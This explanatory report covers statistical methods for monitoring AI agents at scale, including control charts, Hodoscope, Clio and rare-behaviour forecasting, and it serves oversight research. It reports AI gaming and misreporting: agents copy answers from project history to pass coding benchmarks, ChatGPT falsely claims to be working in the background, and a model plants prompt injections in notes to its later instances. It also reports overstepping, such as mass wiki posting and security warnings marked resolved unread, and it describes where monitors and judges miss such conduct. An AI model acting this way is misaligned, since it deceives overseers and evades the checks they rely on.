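The limits of 70 and 130 hold only if violations are independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a discussion paper, argues that a deployed model's outputs are better viewed as parts of a dependent process than as isolated predictions, because they influence later prompts and decisions. An agent that misreads a request at the start may break the same rule at many later steps.

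Suppose that each of the team's trajectories has 20 actions, and that the correlation between violations in any two of them is 0.1. That sounds small. But when violations are this rare, it means that if one action is a violation, each of the other 19 has about a 10% chance of being one, fifty times the baseline. A typical violation therefore comes with about two others. With m actions per trajectory and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the daily count grows by a factor of

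1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

The standard deviation grows by a factor of the square root of 2.9, from 10 to 17, so the correct limits are 49 and 151. An overseer who kept the old limits would have a false alarm about every 13 days on the control chart and about every three weeks on the cumulative sum. With limits that fit the true spread, she would take longer to detect real changes. A rise to 0.22% would take roughly three months to show on the control chart and four weeks on the cumulative sum. This delay is unavoidable, because 50,000 correlated actions carry only as much information about the rate as 17,000 independent ones.

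An overseer can avoid part of the problem by counting trajectories that contain at least one violation. But trajectories may also be correlated, for example when one user sends the same badly worded request fifty times, so it is safer to measure how much the daily counts varied during a quiet period than to trust the formula. If the rate changed during that period, however, the measured spread will be too large and the limits too wide. Shewhart met this problem in 204 measurements of electrical insulation. Their overall standard deviation was 465, but small groups of consecutive measurements gave an estimate of 328, and he based his limits on the small groups. Similarly, she can estimate the spread from the differences between neighbouring days.

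### Many charts at once

A dashboard might have 200 charts, one for each combination of behaviour, model version and team. If each has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm on any day, the dashboard produces one about every two days. Widening every chart's limits to about 4.35 standard deviations would bring the whole dashboard back to roughly one false alarm a year. The team's limits would be about 57 and 143. The overseer would still have a 70% chance of noticing a jump to 0.3% on any given day, but a rise to 0.22% would take about two and a half years to cross the limit. It makes more sense to choose a few serious behaviours in advance, give them narrow limits or a cumulative sum, and accept wide limits on the rest.

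Checking a single chart repeatedly also produces false alarms. Someone who tests each day's rate against the baseline at the usual 95% level will find a statistically significant difference about once every 20 days even when nothing has changed. As *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes, some monitoring methods instead use confidence sequences to test whether a risk stays acceptable throughout deployment. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals wide enough that, with a stated probability, all of them contain the true value, so people can check as often as they like.

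### Changes in the work

Even a real change in the rate may come from the tasks rather than the agents. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes dataset drift, in which a model's inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. An overseer similarly needs to distinguish agents that receive riskier tasks from agents that handle the same tasks worse.

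Suppose the team's agents do two kinds of work. They commit violations in 0.1% of code edits and 0.6% of server changes, and server changes make up a fifth of their actions.

| Situation | Code edits (violations) | Server changes (violations) | Overall rate | Rate at baseline mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40,000 (40) | 10,000 (60) | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| More server work, same behaviour | 30,000 (30) | 20,000 (120) | 0.30% | 0.20% |
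| Less server work, worse behaviour | 45,000 (60) | 5,000 (40) | 0.20% | 0.27% |

The count rises from 100 to 150 when server work doubles, even though the agents behave as before. If server work halves while the violation rate for each kind of task rises by a third, the overall count does not change. The last column separates changes in behaviour from changes in the mix of tasks by weighting the current rate for each kind of task by the baseline shares, 80% and 20%. Epidemiologists use this method, called direct standardisation, to compare death rates in populations of different ages.

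The overseer can also split a change in the overall rate into two sums, added up over the kinds of task:

change in rate = sum of (change in share × old rate) + sum of (new share × change in rate)

In the last row, the move away from server work lowers the rate by 0.05 percentage points, and the worse behaviour raises it by 0.05 points, so the two cancel out.

Standardisation works only for differences that the log records. If the agents still make 10,000 server changes a day but users now ask for more dangerous ones, the violation rate for server changes will rise and look like worse behaviour. Splitting the work into finer categories helps, but each category has fewer violations and a noisier rate. An overseer who charts every category separately also has hundreds of charts to watch again.

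### After a model update

When the company replaces the model behind its agents, its overseer needs two baselines. She uses the old baseline to compare the new model with its predecessor, and a new baseline to notice later changes in the new model. *P Chart*, a software guide from the University of Minnesota Morris, makes a similar distinction between limits calculated from the data on the chart and limits calculated from a fixed standard. A company that always recalculated its limits from recent data could install a model with twice as many violations and see nothing unusual on its chart, which would be centred on 200 a day with limits of 158 and 242.

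The company can run both models and assign tasks to them at random, so that each gets the same mix of work. If the actions are independent and each model handles half of them, the company needs less than two days for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.2% and 0.3% at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference between 0.2% and 0.22%, it needs about 33 days. It should decide beforehand what rate it will accept, and keep the old model available. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends similar steps for hospital laboratories when they change models: an impact assessment, revalidation where warranted, version control and a plan for going back to the old model.

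The new baseline also takes time to collect. With a week of data, the estimated daily average is typically off by about four violations. If it is four too low, the cumulative sum will give a false alarm about every two months. With 30 days of data, the typical error falls to about two. During the first weeks after an update, or after a fix that may not have worked, the overseer can start the cumulative sum at half the alarm level instead of zero. For a one-sigma rise present from the start, this cuts the average detection delay from 10.4 days to 6.4, but false alarms occur every 430 days instead of every 465.

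Small changes over a series of updates can also add up to a large one that is hard to see when each version is compared only with the one before. If each of five updates raises the rate of violations by 10%, a rate of 0.2% becomes 0.32%. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) gives formulas for comparing a model's responses with those of the previous period or with the original baseline. An overseer who wants to notice both sudden and slow changes should calculate both. The framework compares whole distributions with measures such as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's shares. If edits, commands and messages go from 60%, 30% and 10% of actions to 50%, 38% and 12%, the total variation is 10 percentage points.

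### A misread change in ChatGPT

An overseer can keep the work constant by giving every version of a model the same stored test. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, in this way. On a test of 500 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Chance could not produce differences that large in 500 questions. Fortune reported GPT-4's fall as 98% to 2% in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...* (Confino, 2023).

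Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answered yes would score 100% and one that always answered no would score zero, regardless of mathematical ability. The researchers therefore tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers as well. Across both sets, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In most cases the models didn't try dividing the number by possible factors. In one answer, GPT-4 listed every number it should try, then asserted without checking that none of them divided 19,997.

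Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models' behaviour had changed, but that the results gave no evidence of lost capability. They made a similar objection to a programming test in which the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as submitted, and the test did not check whether the code itself was correct.

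Chen and colleagues still found a decline when they later revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers. On the balanced test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June figure is about what a model would get by calling every number composite. The March figure is well above guessing, which is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that all four versions were equally bad. The choice of composites may explain some of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that the models could not use shortcuts such as checking the last digit.

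Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that a change in behaviour alone can break products built on a model. Someone monitoring GPT-4 for a company with such a product would have had good reason to raise an alarm in June, but reporting that the model had lost the ability to recognise primes would have been a mistake. She could have avoided it by charting accuracy on primes and composites separately, along with the share of questions the model answered "yes".

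## What misbehaviour shows up in aggregates but not in single actions?

A false test report or an unrequested deletion is visible in a single trajectory, if the reviewer happens to open the right one. Statistics tell her how common it is and whether it is spreading. Other misbehaviour looks acceptable each time it happens, and people recognise it only when they count or compare many cases. It takes four main forms:

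| Form | A single case looks like | What reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | A harmless quirk | How often it happens |
| Concentrated behaviour | A routine step | Its share in one model, version or setting compared with others |
| Coordinated use | An ordinary request | Similar requests from many accounts |
| Undefined failure | A lapse that no rule mentions | A theme that many cases have in common |

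The forms can overlap. The best-documented habit, for example, was also heavily concentrated in one setting.

### Harmless habits that add up

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including an answer that called ovens "filthy little goblins". A reviewer reading one answer at a time would have had no reason to flag any of them.

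After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

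With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase, and a second analysis found where it was coming from. ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere:

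(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The figure alone doesn't explain the habit, because people who choose a nerdy style may also ask more questions about fantasy games, where mentions of goblins are expected. OpenAI next compared outputs from training that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style, a score that training pushes the model to increase, was higher for the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

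The third of goblin mentions that came from outside the Nerdy personality still needed explaining. OpenAI tracked how often the model used such words during training and found that their use grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy setting to the others. Reusing a model's own answers as training examples can reinforce such a habit. OpenAI searched the examples used for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

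OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even without the Nerdy personality. Employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed immediately. OpenAI instructed the model not to mention the creatures unless they were relevant, and Wired made that instruction public the day before OpenAI published its explanation. If the first analysis had split the count by personality, OpenAI might have found the cause months earlier.

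Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself, but the last part has some outside support. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous models, also saw GPT-5.5 use such words more often. LMArena did not instruct the model to avoid them.

So people noticed the goblins each time, and counting showed how large the increase was and where it was concentrated. In principle, software could have raised the alarm earlier. Suppose "goblin" appeared in one response in 10,000 and OpenAI sampled a million responses a day. The daily count would have risen from 100 to 275, when chance alone typically moves it by about 10. But a new model changes the frequency of thousands of words at once, and because these changes are real, wider control limits won't filter them out. Someone still has to decide which of them matter,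 as the safety researcher did in November by choosing two words.

### Behaviour concentrated in one group

Choosing what to count is harder when the behaviour has no obvious keyword. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that compares distributions of actions between groups without needing a description of misbehaviour in advance. It shows which actions are unusually common in one group, and a person decides whether anything is wrong with them.

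It first has a language model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its likely reason. The summary leaves out file and project names, because otherwise actions would tend to group by project instead of by what the agent was trying to do. For example, a command that displays lines 360 to 380 of a particular file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file", followed by a purpose such as inspecting the surrounding logic.

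A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Hodoscope then projects these lists onto a flat map, where similar actions mostly end up near one another. It estimates where a group's actions are concentrated by placing a small, smooth hill on each of the group's points and adding the hills together. Their total height at any point is the group's estimated density there. Densities are relative to the size of the group, so a group does not look denser just because it has more actions.

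Finally, the tool subtracts the average density of the other groups:

Δ(p) = f(p) − [sum of the other groups' densities at p] / (K − 1)

Here f(p) is the density of the group under study at point p on the map, and K is the number of groups. Suppose there are four models, and at one point the new model has a density of 0.08 while the others have 0.01, 0.02 and 0. The others average 0.01, so the difference is 0.07. The map shows positive differences in red, and a reviewer can click on any point to read the original action.

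A reviewer who prefers a list to a map can have the tool rank the actions. Each action's score is a weight based on the density difference, multiplied by the action's distance on the map from the nearest action already on the list. Multiplying by distance keeps the list from filling up with near-copies of a single action.

Using this method, Zhong and colleagues found a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the test's makers removed from a software project. The makers had left the project's history in place, so an agent could copy the original code from it. On a map of 15 models, a cluster of commands that browsed the history stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as one would expect if it now had to write the code itself.

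Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so the test probably had 16 tasks. In that case, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and the others lost two each. A difference of two tasks could be partly due to chance variation between runs, so the evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger than against the others.

Zhong and colleagues also tested the tool on two problems that were already known. ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating, and here the comparison was between GPT-5's actions on these tasks and on the solvable originals. The other problem involved SWE-bench, which asks agents to repair known faults in real software. Its first run of a model called iQuest-Coder had left future repairs visible in the project history. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would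 read, on average, up to and including the first confirmed violation:

| Test | Violations among the group's actions | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |

The ranking clearly beat random order, but the comparison between groups, the paper's central idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two tests, reading actions from the densest parts of the group's own map worked nearly as well. The violations there formed tight clusters because the agent kept repeating one trick. Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where leaving them out raised the average from 3 to 31. Replacing the language models with older, weaker ones hardly changed the results.

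These numbers also hold only if the reader recognises a violation. The counts came from a fixed rule, such as one that treats any edit to a test file as a violation. In Commit0, someone reading MiniMax-M2.5's actions at random would have reached a violation at about the sixth, but she could easily have taken it for normal work, since programmers often look through a project's history. Claude Opus 4.6 made this mistake when Zhong and colleagues showed it a command that had retrieved the finished repair in the SWE-bench run. It called the command "a routine investigation step", but recognised the problem at once when they told it about the exploit. One action and one judge are little evidence of how often judges make such mistakes, but the case shows how a chart based on an automated judge's verdicts can stay at zero while agents cheat.

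The map shows a reviewer something the command alone does not, that one model searches the history far more than others on the same tasks. This gives her a reason to find out what the model does with the results. But the authors did the reviewing themselves, and two of the three had created ImpossibleBench. Reviewers who know less about how agents cheat might take longer or settle on an innocent explanation for the cluster.

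An overseer can then pass what she finds to her automated judge. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from the map to the instructions of four judges. They then measured how often each judge scored a random cheating trajectory higher than a random honest one, where 50% is guessing. GPT-4o-mini improved from 61.9% to 68.4% and GPT-4.1 from 67.9% to 71.2%. But GPT-5.4-mini, the best of the four, fell from 96.7% to 92.6%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 58% of the cheating, down from 86%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks. A company that updates its judge this way therefore needs to measure the judge's error rates again.

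The paper notes that the method has limits. It needs at least two groups, and it loses much of its advantage when every group misbehaves equally. If both versions of the illustrative company's agent deleted branches at the same rate, subtracting one density from the other would not reveal the deletions. A behaviour that occurs in only one run may be too rare to form a visible cluster. Many differences on a map are also harmless. For example, one model may tend to find faults in a different way.

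Live traffic adds a difficulty that the tests mostly avoided, because a company's teams give their agents different work. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, the models worked on the same benchmark. In live traffic, a red area may show only that one version handles more server changes. The summaries remove project names but not the type of work, so the company would have to compare versions on similar tasks. Processing every action would also be expensive. Zhong and colleagues paid about $35 for 11,855 actions. At that rate, the company's two million actions a day would cost roughly $5,900, so it would probably use a sample or cheaper models.

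### Use spread over many accounts

Someone who wants to misuse an AI system at scale can divide the work among many accounts. Each account makes a few ordinary requests, so a reviewer or judge that checks conversations one at a time finds nothing to object to. In September 2024, Anthropic identified a network of automated accounts that asked Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic to produce spam. *Clio* (2024) reports that the coordinated abuse broke Anthropic's rules even though no single conversation did, and that Anthropic removed the accounts.

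The company found the network with Clio, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in detail. A language model first reads each conversation and answers preset questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Clio converts the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters with k-means, a standard method that repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and then moves the centres, until the clusters stop changing. Another model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and short description for it. The system then arranges thousands of clusters under broader headings so that an analyst can browse them.

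Hodoscope uses many of the same components as Clio, but it was built to highlight differences between groups, while Clio was built to give a picture of everything people do with a model. Clio was also designed to let analysts study conversations without reading them. It instructs its models to leave out private details, discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and uses a final model to remove any description that still contains private information.

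To measure accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but weaker evidence about misbehaviour, because a model wrote the conversations to fit the categories and real ones are messier. In a 2026 guide to Clio, Anthropic itself warns against citing the published accuracy figures to support clusters that judge how a model behaved, because nobody had validated those clusters.

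Anthropic has used Clio to search for coordinated abuse. The accounts it found included some that used an identical, complex prompt to produce sexually explicit role-play and others that resold access to Claude. A search for matching text would have missed several of these cases, but Clio put the requests in the same cluster because they meant the same thing. For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, which would otherwise hide small networks, so that a few authorised staff can trace a cluster back to accounts. Staff investigate a cluster before the company bans anyone on the basis of it.

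Anthropic also used Clio to watch for unexpected problems at uncertain times. It ran Clio after releasing a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's American elections. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as producing campaign material, which its rules prohibit. The paper gives no count of problems that only Clio found, so it is hard to tell how much Clio added to the existing safeguards.

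The third use of aggregates is to check the automated judges themselves. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Clusters where the two disagreed helped to identify possible errors in the classifiers. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play with sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged people asking for help with their own CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics.

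A single missed translation would look like an isolated error, but a cluster of them shows that the classifier's sensitivity is lower for translations, which an average over all traffic would hide. The comparison treats Claude's rating as the correct answer, so a concern that both Claude and the classifiers overlook will not show up as a disagreement.

AI agents can also be the source of scattered activity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Seventeen thousand posts are too many to pass for a test or stray spam, as a single post could. A company can detect such a surge itself if it logs every outside site its agents write to and sets an alert for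 any site that suddenly receives many posts.

### What followed Clio

Clusters of conversations from many accounts are not well suited to detecting a single user whose requests add up to something harmful. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described a method for this case in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. Their example is a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a classifier that scores each click cannot distinguish the two.

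Their system summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, then gives hundreds of these summaries to a model, which writes a report on the user's overall activity. The report cites particular interactions so a person can check whether they support its conclusions. Anthropic's staff compared the individual summaries with the originals and rated 96% of them accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. The reports on overall activity were harder to check, and the authors call them highly reliable without giving a figure. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its written list of harms did not mention.

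But an outside test, reported in the first version of *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), found that hierarchical summarisation improved the detection of harmful computer use by no more than 4%. Each task in the benchmark is harmful on its own, so the result is weak evidence about how well summaries detect click farms, where the harm comes from many actions together. It does suggest that summaries are a poor replacement for judging each task individually.

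Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, now has users outside the company. In a pilot that year, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each use it to investigate their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups received descriptions and percentages but no conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that other AI providers have developed similar platforms, and disputes that Clio's layered safeguards protect users' privacy well enough.

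The pilot showed that the wording of a question can easily distort the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will produce one for each, even where it behaved well. Its example of a bad question asks for each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading involves sitting still. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford study because it suspected that the phrasing had produced misleading clusters. Researchers were not allowed to read the conversations, so they could not have checked them for such errors.

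Cluster descriptions also tend to be exaggerated. The system's instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked about harm. Ordinary help with a legal question can end up in a cluster called "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer given without hedging can be labelled "overconfidence". These instructions help analysts find real harms but also cause more false alarms.

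The size of a cluster does not reliably show how often a behaviour occurs. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and one topic may end up in several clusters because Claude worded its summaries differently. Each conversation is also assigned to only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic. Anthropic advises researchers to measure frequency with categories defined in advance and to use clusters to understand what each category contains. An overseer who finds a worrying cluster should therefore define the behaviour, have people label a random sample of conversations and estimate the rate from those labels.

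### Failures nobody had defined

Clustering conversations by topic may not separate out the ones that went wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses ChatGPT users' reactions to narrow the search for them. People often become frustrated, anxious or discouraged when a model fails them, even if they don't complain or realise what caused it.

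Language models acting as judges search past conversations for ones where the user's mood gets worse. Without a list of failures to look for, they assess whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, quote the evidence and rate the severity. Models then group the diagnoses by theme. OpenAI has done this for millions of conversations in several languages, using only those from users whose settings allow it.

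In one case, ChatGPT told a user that it was working in the background, gave delivery times, and admitted hours later that it couldn't do the work. Another user asked for a small program to delete selected data from a spreadsheet. Because the request was ambiguous, the resulting code deleted entire rows, and the user noticed only after running it and losing the data. A reviewer who read the code beforehand would have seen a plausible answer to the request.

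Repeated offers to continue are a habit like the goblins, on a smaller scale. ChatGPT ended almost every message to one user with the same offer, eight turns in a row, instead of taking the obvious next step. No single offer was a fault, but together they annoyed the user enough that the user asked it to stop.

Sheahan reports that conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This helps direct a search for violations, but Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates. If, for example, violations occurred in 1% of other conversations and 2% of these, 98% of the conversations with a worsening mood would contain none. People also get upset about things unrelated to the model. The share of conversations in which the mood worsens is therefore a poor measure of misbehaviour,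 and OpenAI does not use it as a target.

Some of the finds were lucky. In one conversation, a user had ChatGPT rewrite messages that begged another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge picked out the conversation because it wrongly attributed the distress in the messages to the user. It might have missed a scammer who wrote more cheerful messages.

In the first of two checks on the method, OpenAI tested whether the judges could detect known differences between models. Using only the text of conversations, the judges found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but had more problems with tone, which matched users' complaints that it was less warm. They also found that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. The differences remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. This shows that the judges respond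 to real differences between models, but it can't confirm the new problems they report, because there is no earlier record to compare those with.

For the second check, OpenAI built a test set from real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and human experts labelled the severity of each issue. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o3 and o1, both at estimating severity and on the F1 score, which combines two measures:

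F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The test set contained a higher share of bad behaviour than normal traffic does, which makes judges easier to compare but inflates their precision. Suppose a judge catches 80% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. If half of the test conversations contain a problem, its precision is 94% and its F1 is 0.86. If only 1% do, the same judge's precision is 14% and its F1 is 0.24. The ranking of the three models is therefore more informative than any one score.

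Anthropic's warning about forced answers also applies here. A judge that has to explain why a user became unhappy already has reason to suspect the model, and may attribute to it a frustration that began elsewhere. OpenAI's test set includes harmless conversations, which gives some protection against this, but a company using the method should still have people read a sample of the diagnoses before counting them.

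The method also depends on users responding. ChatGPT's users reply every few minutes, but a coding agent may work alone for hours, and its user sees only the result. An overseer of agents could instead count how often people undo the agent's changes, interrupt it or give it the same task again. Many logs already record these events, and they are easier to count than moods, though an engineer may also undo a change because she has changed her mind.

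OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Staff observed new kinds of failure that had not shown up in the company's pre-deployment tests, and OpenAI paused access. As with the goblins, the company measured the problem only after somebody had seen it, building new tests from the failures. It also added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access.

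In September 2026, OpenAI began to publish reports of new misbehaviour sooner, whether or not it could explain or fix the behaviour. *Be Transparent Only If Asked* (Pearl, 2026) describes the first six reports. One concerns an unreleased model that, during long tasks, wrote summaries of its work so that a later instance of itself could continue. In 27 cases during training, the summaries contained what amounted to prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to steer the model that reads it. Other companies' agents also write such summaries, and their overseers can now search their own logs for the same behaviour without waiting for OpenAI to discover the cause.

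## What do aggregate statistics miss, however well they are computed?

The misbehaviour in most of the examples so far had happened many times before anyone counted it. But an agent can do serious harm by deleting a customer's database once. Counts can also miss misbehaviour that began before the counting did, that affects few users, that the judge classifies as normal work, or that nobody thought to count. A company can fix part of this by connecting missing logs, giving its judge more information and splitting its charts. The rest is inherent in the method, because nobody can observe the rate of something that hasn't happened yet or count something they haven't defined.

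### Acts too rare to have a rate

Suppose reviewers check n items and find no violation. If each item has a probability p of being a violation, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of it is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It explains why 2,000 clean trajectories, in an earlier example, ruled out only rates above about 0.15%. To show with 95% confidence that an act happens less than once in a million actions, a company has to check about three million actions and find none.

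The illustrative company, whose figures are all invented, produces three million actions in a day and a half. Reviewers who read 2,000 actions a day would need more than four years to read them. If the act happened once in a million actions, the agents would commit it about 3,000 times in that time. An automated judge could keep up, but even at 99.9% specificity it would flag about 2,000 harmless actions a day, and someone would have to find the two real cases among them.

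The rule also applies to periods of time. A period without an event is compatible with an average of up to three events per period of that length. After a year in which no agent deleted a customer's database, the company can be 95% confident only that its agents will do so less than three times a year on average, and only if their work and behaviour stay the same. A chart of such deletions would show zeros until the first one happened, and the customer would probably have reported it by the time it appeared on the chart.

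The best reply to this problem is to estimate the risk before the first event. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that usually gets a safe answer may get a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. They call the share of harmful answers the request's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by repeating the request or, for one particular answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each successive piece of text. It therefore measures risk even when no harmful answer has appeared.

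In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a regular pattern:

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

Testers estimate the constants C and k from the ten riskiest requests in a test, then extend the line to larger numbers of requests. In the table's illustration, they have measured the first two rows and forecast the other two.

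| Number of requests | Riskiest request's chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Written as powers of ten, the chances have exponents of −6, −4, −2.67 and −1.78, each two-thirds of the one before. Testers who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no harm. They could still learn from the forecast that a deployment a hundred times larger is likely to include a request that produces harm once in 60 attempts.

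Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, used up to 1,000 of them to make a forecast, and compared the forecast with the results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000.

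But some forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the test requests. This is an advantage because an underestimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

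In another experiment, more relevant to overseeing agents, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. When none of the test instructions had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. A company would most need a forecast in those cases, and the advantage there was small. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in more open situations.

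The method assumes that people will send the same mix of requests after release as during the test. The experiments also covered only deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. If the illustrative company had tested 1,000 tasks, its agents would pass that limit after 25 days.

Repeated testing takes a lot of compute for agents too. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would take 100,000 trajectories, as many as the company's traffic produces in two and a half days. Even if all 100 runs of a task were clean, its failure rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. Forecasting therefore helps most with harms that testers can already describe and can provoke at least occasionally. If an act must not happen even once, the company needs a way to block it before it happens.

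### Misbehaviour in the baseline

A control chart detects changes from a baseline, so it misses problems that were already present when the baseline was measured. Suppose that 60 of the 100 daily violations in the team from the earlier examples come from agents marking security warnings as resolved without reading them. The agents have done this since they were first deployed, so the baseline month includes these violations, and the daily count stays between the control limits of 70 and 130. If somebody fixed the habit, the count would fall to about 40 and set off an alarm.

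In this example, the judge at least labels the 60 cases as violations, so the overseer can ask whether a rate of 0.2% is acceptable. She has less information when software learns what is normal from unlabelled traffic. If agents already exchange unauthorised notes during the month the software learns from, it will treat them as normal. Comparing versions won't show that the notes are a problem if every version exchanges them.

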